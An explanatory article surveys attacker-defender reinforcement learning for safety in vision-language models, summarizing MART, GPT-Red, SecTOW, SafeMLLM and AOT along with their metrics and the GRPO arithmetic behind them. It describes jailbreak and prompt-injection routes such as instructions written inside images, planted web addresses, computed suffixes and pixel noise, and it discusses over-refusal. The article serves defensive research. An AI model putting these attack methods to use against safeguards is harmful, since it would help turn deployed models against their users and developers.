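# Training attacker and defender models against each other with reinforcement learning for multimodal safety

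## What it means to train an attacker and a defender together

Attacker–defender training makes an AI model (the defender) safer by pairing it with a second model (the attacker) that tries to make it fail. In each round, the attacker writes inputs meant to draw a harmful or disobedient response from the defender. A judge, which may be a third model or a simple rule, decides whether the attempt worked. The round ends with an update that trains the attacker to write inputs that work and the defender to resist them.

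Developers took up the idea because manual red teaming is slow. People probe a model by hand and report what breaks, and the developer then trains the model on what they found. According to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), over 350 people red-teamed Meta's Llama 2-Chat for several months. A trained attacker is limited mainly by computing power, but its attacks may not be varied enough. The defender may become robust in general, or it may only learn to resist the attacks its own attacker happened to produce. Developers can't tell which has happened from inside the training loop, because the attacker stops winning in both cases.

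### Models that take pictures, and how people attack them

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a circuit board and ask which part has burnt out. Some of these models also work as agents. An agent receives a screenshot of a browser, returns the next click or keystroke, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it finishes the task.

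Jailbreaks and prompt injections involve different adversaries and call for different responses. In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user, who wants help that the model shouldn't give, and the model should refuse or give a safe partial answer. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else has planted an instruction in a web page, an email or an image, and the model encounters it while working on the user's task. The model should ignore the instruction and finish the task. An agent that stops at the first sign of tampering protects the user's data but doesn't do what the user asked.

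*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that OpenAI trains against its own models. The paper uses "prompt injection" in a wider sense that also includes direct injections, in which the user's message tries to override the application developer's instructions. Some of the paper's best evidence concerns direct injections.

Images give an attacker routes that text does not, and the simplest is to put writing inside the picture. A model that can read a street sign can also read an instruction printed on one, and a filter that checks only the typed text will miss it. Wallace and colleagues built training tasks in which the attacker can submit only a finished image. One resulting image was a genuine-looking coffee receipt with a planted web address.

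A picture can also supply the harmful part of a request. For example, the image may show a dangerous object while the text asks how to make "this". The question looks harmless on its own, so the defender has to judge the image and text together. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language defender on such image-question pairs, with an attacker that rewrites only the question.

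The remaining route is for an adversary to compute tiny changes to many pixel values to push the model's output in a chosen direction. A person may not notice these changes. Research on training against an opponent began with this kind of attack.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the defender fail. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one of several attacks on it succeeds. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of success, the same defender would have an attack success rate of 5% with one attack per case and about 64% with twenty.

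The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defender refuses. It has to be read alongside the attack success rate, because a model can get 0% attack success by refusing everything or 0% over-refusal by answering everything. A fall in attack success during training therefore means little unless the change in over-refusal is also known. Dai and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on stock refusals to harmful image–question pairs tends to make it refuse harmless pairs as well. For agents, the equivalent check is whether they still complete the user's task.

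### The min-max objective

The early work studied image classifiers, networks that only name what a picture shows. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's error, then moved every pixel a small fixed step in that direction. For one photograph, a step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed a classifier's answer.

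On handwritten digits, with a larger step, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures. They then added altered pictures to the training data and kept recomputing them to target the network in its current state. This training cut the error rate on altered pictures to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and these still misclassified at least 86% of the altered pictures. The benefit therefore came from aiming the changes at the network's weak points, since extra variety in the data did almost nothing.

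Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its general form. In words: choose the model that does least badly when an attacker does the most damage the rules allow. As a formula:

$$\min_{w}\; \operatorname{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\,\max_{d \in S}\; L(w,\; x+d,\; y)\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, and *w* the weights of the network. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network is. The attacker picks the change *d*, from the set *S* of permitted changes, that makes the loss largest. For example, *S* might contain all changes that move no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. E is the average of this worst-case loss over the pictures the network is meant to handle. Training looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

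A very low value guarantees that almost no change inside *S* fools the network, whatever method an adversary uses to find it, but only if the search has found the true maximum. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several test pictures from 100,000 random starting points, taking many small steps each time. The final losses bunched closely together with no outliers, and they concluded that no other gradient-based method was likely to do much better. Their trained networks kept an accuracy of 89% on digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. A weaker search during training is risky, and Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, identified a failure of one-step methods known as "catastrophic overfitting".

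Both conditions are much harder to meet with language models. The permitted set includes everything a user might type or a web page might contain, and nobody can define its boundary. Searching that set is also harder, because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps and a judge's verdict usually provides no gradient. A trained attacker therefore replaces the exact inner maximum. It finds inputs that work, but its success doesn't measure how much worse the undiscovered ones are.

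Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep the min-max form for text-only models in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The attacker chooses prompts to lower a safety score, and the defender chooses responses to raise it. The researchers prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if the two reached an equilibrium, but acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach one exactly.

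### From pictures to prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another. The target was a text-only chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. At first they only prompted the attacker for questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply.

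Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The more offensive the chatbot's reply, the higher the attacker's score. The most successful version drew an offensive reply over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It mostly asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, because that question usually worked. They penalized the attacker during training for drifting from its starting behaviour, and this version had the weakest penalty they tested.

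They did not retrain the chatbot, but they proposed training both models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network generates fake pictures and another learns to detect them. A chatbot trained on that attacker's output would presumably have learned mostly about invisibility.

A year later, Ge and colleagues at Meta trained an attacker and a defender against each other. They also worked with text-only models, but used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The attacker and defender started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attacker learned from about 1,700 hand-written attack prompts how to turn a given prompt into a similar one.

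Each round began with the attacker writing variations on prompts that had worked in the previous round. The defender answered them, and two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, while the defender learned from its own answers that scored well on both measures. Ge and colleagues left out one flat refusal, for example, because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness despite scoring 0.91 for safety.

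The share of unsafe answers, as the safety model scored them, went as follows.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts kept out of training | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| An outside set, from Anthropic | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

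The attacker did slightly better in round 2 than in round 1 even though the defender had improved on both fixed sets by then, so the attacker was keeping up. By round 4 only one attack in ten worked, and Ge and colleagues stopped because so few successes left them too little material for another round.

The gains are smaller when people judge the answers. On the hand-written prompts, unsafe answers fell by 84.7% according to the safety model but by 53.7% according to human raters. The same safety model had selected the training examples, so the defender probably learned some of that model's biases as well as safer behavior. On the outside set, human raters still found a drop in unsafe answers, from 12.1% to 4.9%. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% between the first and last rounds on Meta's own test questions and barely changed on an outside set.

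The two sets in the table that stayed the same across rounds contain ordinary sentences written by people, much like the prompts the attacker had learned from. In a side experiment that tests more directly how broadly the defender's training generalises, Ge and colleagues also trained defenders against strings of odd characters that a gradient search appends to a harmful request. These attacks were the most effective in the first round but quickly lost effectiveness as the defender learned to recognise them. Defenders that learned to resist them improved only modestly on ordinary prompts.

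### Fixed data, frozen attackers and learning attackers

A developer can train the defender on attacks from a fixed dataset. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 red-team attacks on Anthropic's text models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Such a dataset is inexpensive, and researchers can read it to see what it covers, but its attacks don't change as the defender learns. Wallace and colleagues argue that defenders quickly fit the patterns in datasets of this size and remain vulnerable to adversaries who adapt.

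A frozen attacker is a model that writes new attacks but does not learn as the defender trains. It can write any number of prompts, but they all draw on the same repertoire. In a comparison by Ge and colleagues, a frozen attacker that imitated a few example attacks succeeded least often of all the methods, and the defender trained against it improved the least. Developers can strengthen a frozen attacker by letting it test drafts on the defender and revise them. This tailors each attack to the defender, but the attacker starts the next one with the same skills.

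An attacker that keeps learning retains what it learned from earlier attacks. Once the defender fixes a weakness, the attacker no longer earns a reward for exploiting it, so training pushes the attacker to find others. Training both sides together is called self-play, and in Liu and colleagues' system a single model plays both roles.

Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller model from the GPT-5 series to resist direct prompt injection in text, comparing three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could revise its drafts, and one trained by self-play. On held-out tests, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and reached the highest final score. However, five of the six direct-injection benchmarks described in the paper consist of attacks written by GPT-Red, which is itself a product of self-play. If the held-out tests used these attacks, they favoured the self-play defender,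 and its advantage may be overstated.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different judge and smaller models (3 to 14 billion parameters). Across 14 safety benchmarks, their self-play models resisted attacks better than models trained on static attack data. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacks drifted towards a few themes. All of these comparisons used text, so they support using a learning attacker for vision-language models only by analogy.

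### How the models learn from success and failure

Most current systems update one or both models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model that solves mathematics problems. Both GRPO and the earlier standard, PPO (proximal policy optimization), compare an output's reward with an expected reward. PPO trains an additional model, often about as large as the main model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

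Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token (word or piece of a word) in an output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also caps the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the attacker samples 8 attacks for one task. An attack earns 1 if the defender fails and 0 otherwise, and 2 of the 8 succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same sum for other outcomes gives:

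| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces an attack most strongly when it is the only one that succeeds. This helps the attacker learn newly discovered attacks, but also makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked first.

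If all 8 attacks fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attacker then learns nothing from the group, even if some of the failed attempts came close. The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual fix, a tiny constant that keeps the division defined.

Empty groups become common as the defender improves. When each attack has a 25% chance of success, all 8 fail about one time in ten. At 5% they all fail two times in three, and at 1% more than nine times in ten. A similar shortage of successful attacks ended Ge and colleagues' experiment. Larger groups help. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, which at a 5% success rate would leave only about 4% of groups empty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods,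 notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than competing methods. Each extra sample requires another response from the defender and another verdict from the judge. Dai and colleagues instead address the shortage by giving each model a short warm-up before the rounds begin.

The same arithmetic applies to the defender, which samples several responses to each attack. If all of them earn the same reward, the defender learns nothing from that attack. Under GRPO, it therefore learns only from attacks that it resists in some samples but not others, and the set of such attacks changes every round.

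## Deciding whether the attacker changes text, pixels or whole images

Before training starts, a developer has to decide what the attacker may change, which fixes the set *S* in the min-max formula. An attacker has more options against a vision-language model than against an image classifier. It could reword the question, add faint noise to the picture, edit the objects in it or supply a new picture.

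The defender trains only on failures that its attacker can produce. If the attacker can reword the question but must take its pictures from a fixed dataset in which no picture contains written instructions, the defender gets no practice at ignoring instructions in pictures, however many rounds it trains. The attacker's success rate can still fall to zero. The attackers in SecTOW and CEMMA, two such training loops for vision-language models, write only text.

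In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how well adversarial training on text protects against attacks through pictures. They applied two existing methods for language models, R2D2 and CAT, to the language parts of six vision-language models, then reattached the parts that process images. They tested the models against GCG, which appends a computed string to the request, and FigStep, which puts the harmful words into the picture as writing. CAT cut GCG's average success rate from 59% to about 10%, but FigStep's only from 35% to 19%. R2D2 cut GCG's from 59% to 23% and FigStep's from 35% to 26%. Both methods gave some protection against FigStep, but the attack still succeeded more than half as often as before.

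### Adding noise to pixels or embeddings

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. An adapter converts these into embeddings, each of which is a row of numbers that represents one token inside the model, and a language decoder processes them together with the embeddings of the text. An attacker can search for adversarial noise to add to the pixels or to the embeddings computed from them.

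Pixel noise works as it did for classifiers, and the limit is often 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A developer can then train the whole model to refuse harmful requests despite the noise. A cheaper option is to train only the adapter, so that a noisy picture and its clean original produce nearly the same embeddings. If *F* stands for the encoder and adapter together, *x* for the picture and *d* for the noise, training minimises

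$$\lVert F(x+d) - F(x) \rVert^2$$

This requires no harmful requests and leaves the decoder unchanged, but it protects only against noise. A picture with an instruction printed on it contains no noise, so the adapter will pass the instruction on.

Yin and colleagues add noise to the embeddings instead of changing pixels or text. They argue that a joint search over pixels and text would be slow, because every change to the image must pass through a heavy vision encoder and every change to the text requires a search through the vocabulary. Their system, SafeMLLM, finds the noise with a gradient search instead of an attacker model.

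In the first step of each cycle, the defender's weights stay fixed. The search places one block of free embeddings before a harmful request, where the image would normally go, and another after it, where an attacker might append a string. It adjusts both blocks until the defender is more likely to begin with a compliant opening than with a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo writes one opening of each kind for every request. In the second step, the blocks stay fixed and training updates the defender's weights to make the refusal more likely again. The next cycle draws new requests and reinitializes both blocks.

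Let *p*(*r*) be the probability of the refusal and *p*(*c*) the probability of the compliant opening, given a request with the two blocks around it. The loss in the second step, summed over the requests *n*, is equivalent to

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\sum_{n}\Bigl[\log p(r_n) + \lambda\,\log\frac{p(r_n)}{p(r_n)+p(c_n)}\Bigr]$$

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second depends only on the ratio of the two openings' probabilities, and λ sets its weight. If the refusal is nine times as likely as the compliant opening, the fraction is 0.9 and the penalty is about 0.1. If the odds are reversed, the fraction is 0.1 and the penalty is 2.3. The attack step uses the same expression with *r* and *c* exchanged. Yin and colleagues compare the two openings because an attack that only makes refusals unlikely can make the model produce nonsense, which is no use to an adversary.

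Another term trains the defender to keep answering ordinary questions about pictures. The adapter and the decoder are updated with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The vision encoder doesn't change.

Yin and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 13 billion parameters in this way and tested them with six published attacks. In the first four, the adversary has the finished model's weights. The table gives attack success rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over the six models.

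| Attack | What it changes | Original models | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Noise in the picture | 64.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | Noise in the picture | 35.8% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG | Computed string after the request | 59.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Natural-sounding text around the request | 81.2% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | Harmful words written in the picture | 35.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
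| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful keywords moved into the picture | 16.5% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

The last two rows are the most interesting because SafeMLLM's attack step uses no images. The defenders learned to refuse requests surrounded by abstract noise, which also protected them against writing in images. This may be because the search can give the embeddings any values, including ones close to those an image of writing would produce.

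The block in front of the request seems to stand in for the picture. When Yin and colleagues left it out, ImgJP succeeded 23% of the time against the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP and 5% against MiniGPT-v4 of the same size. When they left out the rear block instead, the success rates were 1% and 2%. With both blocks in place, ImgJP never succeeded against either model.

The success rates of zero are less certain than they look. Each model faced 100 requests for ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN and 40 for VAA, and even 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the responses, also wrote the refusals used to train the defenders, so they were to some extent trained to give answers that it would rate as safe.

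The usefulness test is fairly easy too, because a defender can easily tell its 100 ordinary questions about pictures apart from harmful requests. Harmless questions that merely sound dangerous would test over-refusal better. When Yin and colleagues dropped the term for ordinary questions, the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v4 and InstructBLIP refused so often that their usefulness scores fell to about 2 out of 10, compared with 6.8 and 7.3 with the term.

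The same experiments included VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed dataset of harmful pictures and questions paired with safe answers. Averaged over the study's two LLaVA models, it cut FigStep's success rate from 43% to 1% but ImgJP's only from 67% to 62%. On the smaller LLaVA, ImgJP's success rate rose from 75% to 88%. VLGuard's data protected against harmful content in pictures but did little against an adversary who searches for weaknesses in the finished model.

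### What gradients gain and what they cost

A gradient search gets a signal from every attempt, whereas GRPO gets none when a whole group of attempts fails. Because the search uses the defender's output probabilities, it can calculate which small change would make a refusal slightly less likely, even when the defender refuses every time. It also needs no judge during training and no second large model.

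The drawback is that the search can only optimize a goal that changes smoothly with the defender's probabilities. Harmful help is hard to express in that form, so SafeMLLM instead optimizes for a response that begins with a given compliant sentence. This is an imperfect substitute, because a defender might begin with that sentence and then give nothing harmful, or begin with a warning and then give the harmful help anyway.

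The attacks are also blocks of numbers, so a developer can't read them to find out which pretexts work on the model, and no user could type them. The search starts afresh in every cycle, so it doesn't accumulate a range of attacks over time.

It's hard to say how well this sort of training prepares a defender for attacks written in plain language. Ge and colleagues found that text-only defenders trained on gradient-made strings improved only modestly on ordinary prompts. SafeMLLM's result against AutoDAN is much better, but AutoDAN is an automated search run against the model's weights, which differs from a person inventing a convincing cover story. None of the six attacks tests the defender against a person who keeps trying new stories.

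### An image editor as the attacker

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, so the attacker can be any model whose outputs vary. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that edits images. Its system, AOT (Adversarial Opponent Training), targets perception errors rather than harmful answers. The defender answers multiple-choice questions about a picture, such as where one object is relative to another, and the attacker edits the picture to make the defender answer wrongly. In one example, a model correctly locates a phone relative to a bottle, then gets it wrong after a canister appears nearby.

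An off-the-shelf image editor makes a poor attacker because its edits can make the question ambiguous. When Bao and colleagues asked Qwen-Image-Edit to add something confusing to a picture, it inserted the object that the question was about. If the question is where the bicycle is relative to the boat, adding a second bicycle leaves it without a clear answer.

They therefore built a dataset, AOT-SFT, for the editor to imitate before the rounds began. It starts from photographs with questions about spatial relations. An image generator extends each photograph beyond its edges to make the scene busier. A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters then discards collages, pictures that look artificial, and pictures with extra copies of the objects in the question. Of the remaining pictures, only those for which the defender answers the question correctly move to the next step.

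The large model next proposes an object to add as a distraction and a place to put it. The place must not overlap the objects in the question, and the new object's description must not name them. The generator paints the object in, and the picture enters the editor's training dataset only if the defender now gets the answer wrong.

In each of the three rounds that follow, the attacker trains on 300 pictures against a frozen copy of the defender from the previous round, using a method called Flow-GRPO. This adapts GRPO to image generators that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps (40 in AOT). Normally each step is fully determined by the previous one, so there is no probability for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to some of the steps, so that each of those is drawn from a bell curve whose centre the model computes. The probability of such a draw has a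 simple formula, so training can make the steps behind a high-scoring picture more likely, much as it does with the tokens of a high-scoring text.

An edit that fails a validity check earns a reward of 0. A valid edit earns 1 if the defender answers wrongly in both of two tries, and 0.2 otherwise. The second try is meant to filter out edits that succeed by luck, but it probably filters out few, because both tries use deterministic decoding, which normally produces the same answer twice.

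The 0.2 changes what the attacker learns when nothing works. With GRPO's usual arithmetic, two groups of eight edits would receive the following advantages:

| Group of 8 edits | Invalid edit | Valid edit, defender right | Valid edit, defender wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invalid, 5 valid failures, 1 success | −0.85 | −0.17 | +2.54 |
| 2 invalid, 6 valid failures | −1.73 | +0.58 | – |

In the first group, training strongly reinforces the one success. The second group has no success, but the attacker still learns to avoid invalid edits, so training continues. However, this encourages some caution, because an editor that returned every picture unchanged would also receive 0.2 each time.

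After its update, the attacker produces a new batch of edited pictures. The frozen defender answers each one ten times with random sampling, and a picture goes into the next training set only if three to seven of the answers are correct. This filter avoids most groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, which give GRPO no training signal. Such groups make up less than 1% of groups of eight answers when the defender is right half the time, and about 6% when it is right 30% or 70% of the time. The defender then trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gets a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 more for giving it in the requested format.

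### When an edit stops being an attack

The size limit on pixel noise is meant to keep the true answer the same, but an image editor has no such limit. Suppose the question is whether the phone is to the left or right of the bottle, and the editor moves the phone to the other side. A defender that changes its answer is now correct, and the answer key is wrong. Rewarding the edit would teach the attacker to win by changing the true answer, and training the defender on the old answer would teach it to ignore what the picture shows.

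An edited picture therefore counts as an attack only if the original answer to the question is still correct after the edit. AOT tests this indirectly by comparing the region around each object in the question before and after the edit, using SSIM (structural similarity). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and gives 1 for identical regions. If any region scores below 0.3, the attacker gets no reward, even if the edit fools the defender.

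This check examines only the regions where the original objects are, so it would miss a second bicycle added elsewhere in the picture, which was the mistake the untrained editor made. Bao and colleagues screened for duplicates when they built the starting dataset, but the reward in the later rounds has no term for them. The threshold of 0.3 is also lenient enough to let the editor alter the objects themselves. A change of colour might pass if the outline stays the same, which would matter for any question about colour.

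A stricter check would also have drawbacks. If the attacker couldn't change anything that affected the scene, it could only add faint noise. A vision-language model could answer the question again for each edited picture, but the edit might distract it in the same way as the defender. People could check a sample by hand, which wouldn't provide a reward for every edit but would show how many of the supposed successes are mistakes in the answer key.

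### What three rounds of edits added

The defender in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. VStar and HRBench test whether a model can pick out details in complex, high-resolution pictures, and HRBench comes in 4K and 8K versions. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The table compares the defender after each round with the original model and with a control that Bao and colleagues trained only on clean pictures.

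| Defender | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.01 | 64.12 | 64.88 | 77.12 |
| Trained on clean pictures only | 74.79 | 71.75 | 70.62 | 79.75 |
| After round 1 | 75.63 | 71.38 | 69.38 | 80.07 |
| After round 2 | 77.31 | 72.00 | 69.88 | 80.35 |
| After round 3 | 80.25 | 72.38 | 71.50 | 80.00 |

Most of the defender's improvement over the original model comes from training on clean pictures, not from the attacker. Clean training accounted for 7.63 of the 8.26 points gained on HRBench-4K and 5.74 of the 6.62 gained on HRBench-8K. After the first round, the adversarially trained defender scored slightly below the clean-data control on both versions.

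The exception is VStar, where the final defender leads the control by 5.46 points. Bao and colleagues built their attacks from pictures in a VStar dataset, so the attacker helped most on the test closest to its training material. The test is also small. The reported percentages fit 238 questions, which would make the lead 13 questions, and some of that could be chance.

The results look more encouraging for models that the attacker wasn't trained against. Bao and colleagues trained four other models, from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 families, on the edited pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL. After training on the third round's pictures, all four beat their own clean-data controls, by 2.1 to 4.6 points on VStar and by 1.6 to 4.0 points on HRBench-4K. The attacker's distractions evidently trouble vision-language models in general. But because the pictures were aimed at a different defender, these gains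 don't depend on an attacker that adapts to the model being trained, and a good fixed dataset of edited pictures would have produced them too.

Existing fixed datasets did less well. The best distraction dataset in the comparison brought the Qwen2.5-VL defender to 76.05 on VStar and 67.12 on HRBench-4K. This favours AOT, but the clean pictures alone also easily beat that dataset on HRBench-4K, so the quality of the underlying pictures may matter more there than the distractions in them.

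Bao and colleagues also varied which attacks the defender trained on. The clean-data control is in the first row for comparison.

| Training pictures | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 74.79 | 71.75 |
| All edited pictures | 76.47 | 70.75 |
| Easiest edited pictures only | 76.47 | 71.00 |
| Hardest edited pictures only | 73.11 | 69.88 |
| Medium difficulty, with the SSIM filter | 77.31 | 72.00 |
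| Medium difficulty, without the SSIM filter | 77.31 | 70.75 |

Training on the hardest attacks gave worse results than training on no attacks. This is in tension with the min-max formula, which calls for the most damaging change the rules allow. One reason is that under GRPO, a defender that fails every time has no successful answer to learn from. Faulty answer keys may be another. If an edit changes the true answer but not the key, a good defender will be marked wrong nearly every time, and the image will be counted among the hardest. Removing the SSIM filter lowered the HRBench-4K score by 1.25 points and did not lower the VStar score, which is consistent with the answer-key explanation but doesn't prove it.

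None of these scores is an attack success rate. The test pictures are difficult, but nobody edited them to fool this defender, and Bao and colleagues don't report how often a new attacker could beat the finished model. Their results support the claim that edited pictures can improve perception a little beyond what ordinary training achieves, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the defender would withstand someone trying to mislead it.

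The attacker's starting examples only added objects, but after training it also removed or replaced objects, combined several changes, or altered pixels too faintly for a person to notice. An attacker that only writes text could not have found any of these methods. Bao and colleagues show them through examples and give no counts, so the attacker may still have relied mostly on one or two.

After training on the edits, the defender's accuracy rose slightly on all five tests of general ability, for example from 60.33 to 61.53 on MMStar and from 80.96 to 81.35 on questions about diagrams. AOT rewards only correct answers, so the defender could not gain by refusing to answer, as a model can in safety training.

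### From wrong answers to harmful ones

A developer could use much of AOT's machinery for safety: an image editor trained through reinforcement learning, a validity check that cancels the reward for edits that break the rules, and a filter that picks out attacks the defender resists only some of the time. Better perception might even improve safety directly, since a model that overlooks the weapon in a photograph can't take it into account when deciding how to respond, but Bao and colleagues didn't test this.

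In AOT, a program can check the defender's choice against the correct letter. There is no answer key for whether a long reply gives harmful help, which is a matter of judgement. Bao and colleagues name such open-ended tasks as a significant challenge for their method.

For jailbreaks, the validity check would also have to change to test whether the request is still harmful after the edit. If the editor has turned a dangerous object in the picture into a kettle, a helpful answer is no longer a failure. SSIM could show that the object still looks roughly the same, but not whether the picture and the question together still make a harmful request.

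An edit to a harmless request must keep the request harmless. If the edit introduces something dangerous, the defender should refuse, and training it to answer would make it less safe. In a prompt injection, the user's task must remain possible. If the attacker covers the price the user asked about, an agent can fail to report it without having obeyed a planted instruction.

Some attacks require control of both the image and the text. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu study requests in which the image and the text each look harmless and express harmful intent only when combined. Because such examples are scarce, they built ImpForge, which uses reinforcement learning with several rewards designed for the task to generate them across 14 subject areas. An attacker that can only reword questions or only edit images has to work with whatever it already has for the other input, so it can't produce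 many of these combinations.

Similar choices arise for sound and video. Yin and colleagues caution that SafeMLLM may not protect against audio or video attacks, since they worked only with images and text. An attacker for a speech model could add noise to a recording, change the speaker's tone or insert new words, and each change would need its own test of whether the request had stayed the same. With video, editing a few frames could change what happens in the clip, so comparing regions of a single picture wouldn't be enough. If the defender is an image generator, the attacker can write text, but the judge has to assess pictures.

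The table lists the channels that the main systems use. GPT-Red appears twice because in some of its training tasks the attacker can submit only a finished image. DMAST trains agents that read web pages, and its attacker plants content on those pages.

| Channel | Systems that train on it | What the attacker can't change through this channel |
|---|---|---|
| Text | SecTOW, CEMMA and GPT-Red; SafeMLLM, by Yin and colleagues, through embeddings that stand in for text | What the picture shows |
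| Pixels | SafeMLLM, through embeddings that stand in for the picture | The wording of the request |
| Edited image | AOT, by Bao and colleagues | The wording of the question |
| Generated image | GPT-Red | The user's request |
| Screen region | DMAST | The user's instruction to the agent |

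## Running the alternating loop on a vision-language model

Once a developer has decided what the attacker may change, the two models can train in turns. In SecTOW, Dai and colleagues use two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, one as the attacker and the other as the defender. Both learn through GRPO. The attacker receives an image and writes a question to go with it, but can't change the image. The loop runs for three rounds, though some seemingly routine steps mattered more than the number of rounds.

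### Preparing the data and the two models

The training data consists of two pools of image–question pairs. The harmful pool has 2,000 pairs from VLGuard, the fixed safety dataset that Yin and colleagues used as a comparison. The harmless pool has 16,710 pairs, of which 977 come from VLGuard and the rest from two general collections, RLHF-V and M3IT. Dai and colleagues split both pools into three equal parts, one per round, so the attacker gets about 670 new harmful pairs and 5,570 new harmless ones each round.

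At first, the defender refuses too rarely and the attacker succeeds too rarely for GRPO to improve either model much. Each model therefore gets a short period of training, called a cold start, before the rounds begin.

Dai and colleagues cold-start the defender with supervised fine-tuning on all of VLGuard's training pairs. They stop early, before the model starts refusing harmless questions. At that point, attacks from MM-SafetyBench still succeed 43% of the time, compared with 67% for the original model.

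The attacker has a worse problem, because with prompting alone it weakens the requests it rewrites. The unaltered requests in JailBreakV-28k, a large collection of jailbreak attempts, worked on the original Qwen2-VL-7B 19% of the time, but only 0.84% of the attacker's versions did, perhaps because an ordinary model tones down a harmful request when it rewords it. For its cold start, the attacker is trained with GRPO on 30% of the first round's data, with the original Qwen2-VL-7B as its opponent, before it is trained against the better-defended model.

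### One round, step by step

Each round begins with the attacker. It receives either a harmful pair, whose question it has to rework, or a harmless picture, for which it has to invent a harmful question. It writes several questions for each input, reasoning in text before each one. The defender's weights stay fixed while it answers these questions with the picture in view. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made by Meta, then decides whether each answer is unsafe. The attacker's reward is a product of two scores:

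$$R_{\text{att}} = S_{\text{attack}} \times S_{\text{format}}$$

The first score is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the attacker uses the required format, which is reasoning followed by a question. The attacker gets no reward for a successful question in the wrong format.

After this update, the attacker writes a large batch of new questions from the same part of the data. Dai and colleagues put each question to the defender *n* times and keep only those that succeed in at least half the tries. This removes most attacks that worked once by luck. With ten tries, for example, an attack that works 30% of the time would pass the filter in about 15% of cases, while one with a 70% success rate would pass in about 95%.

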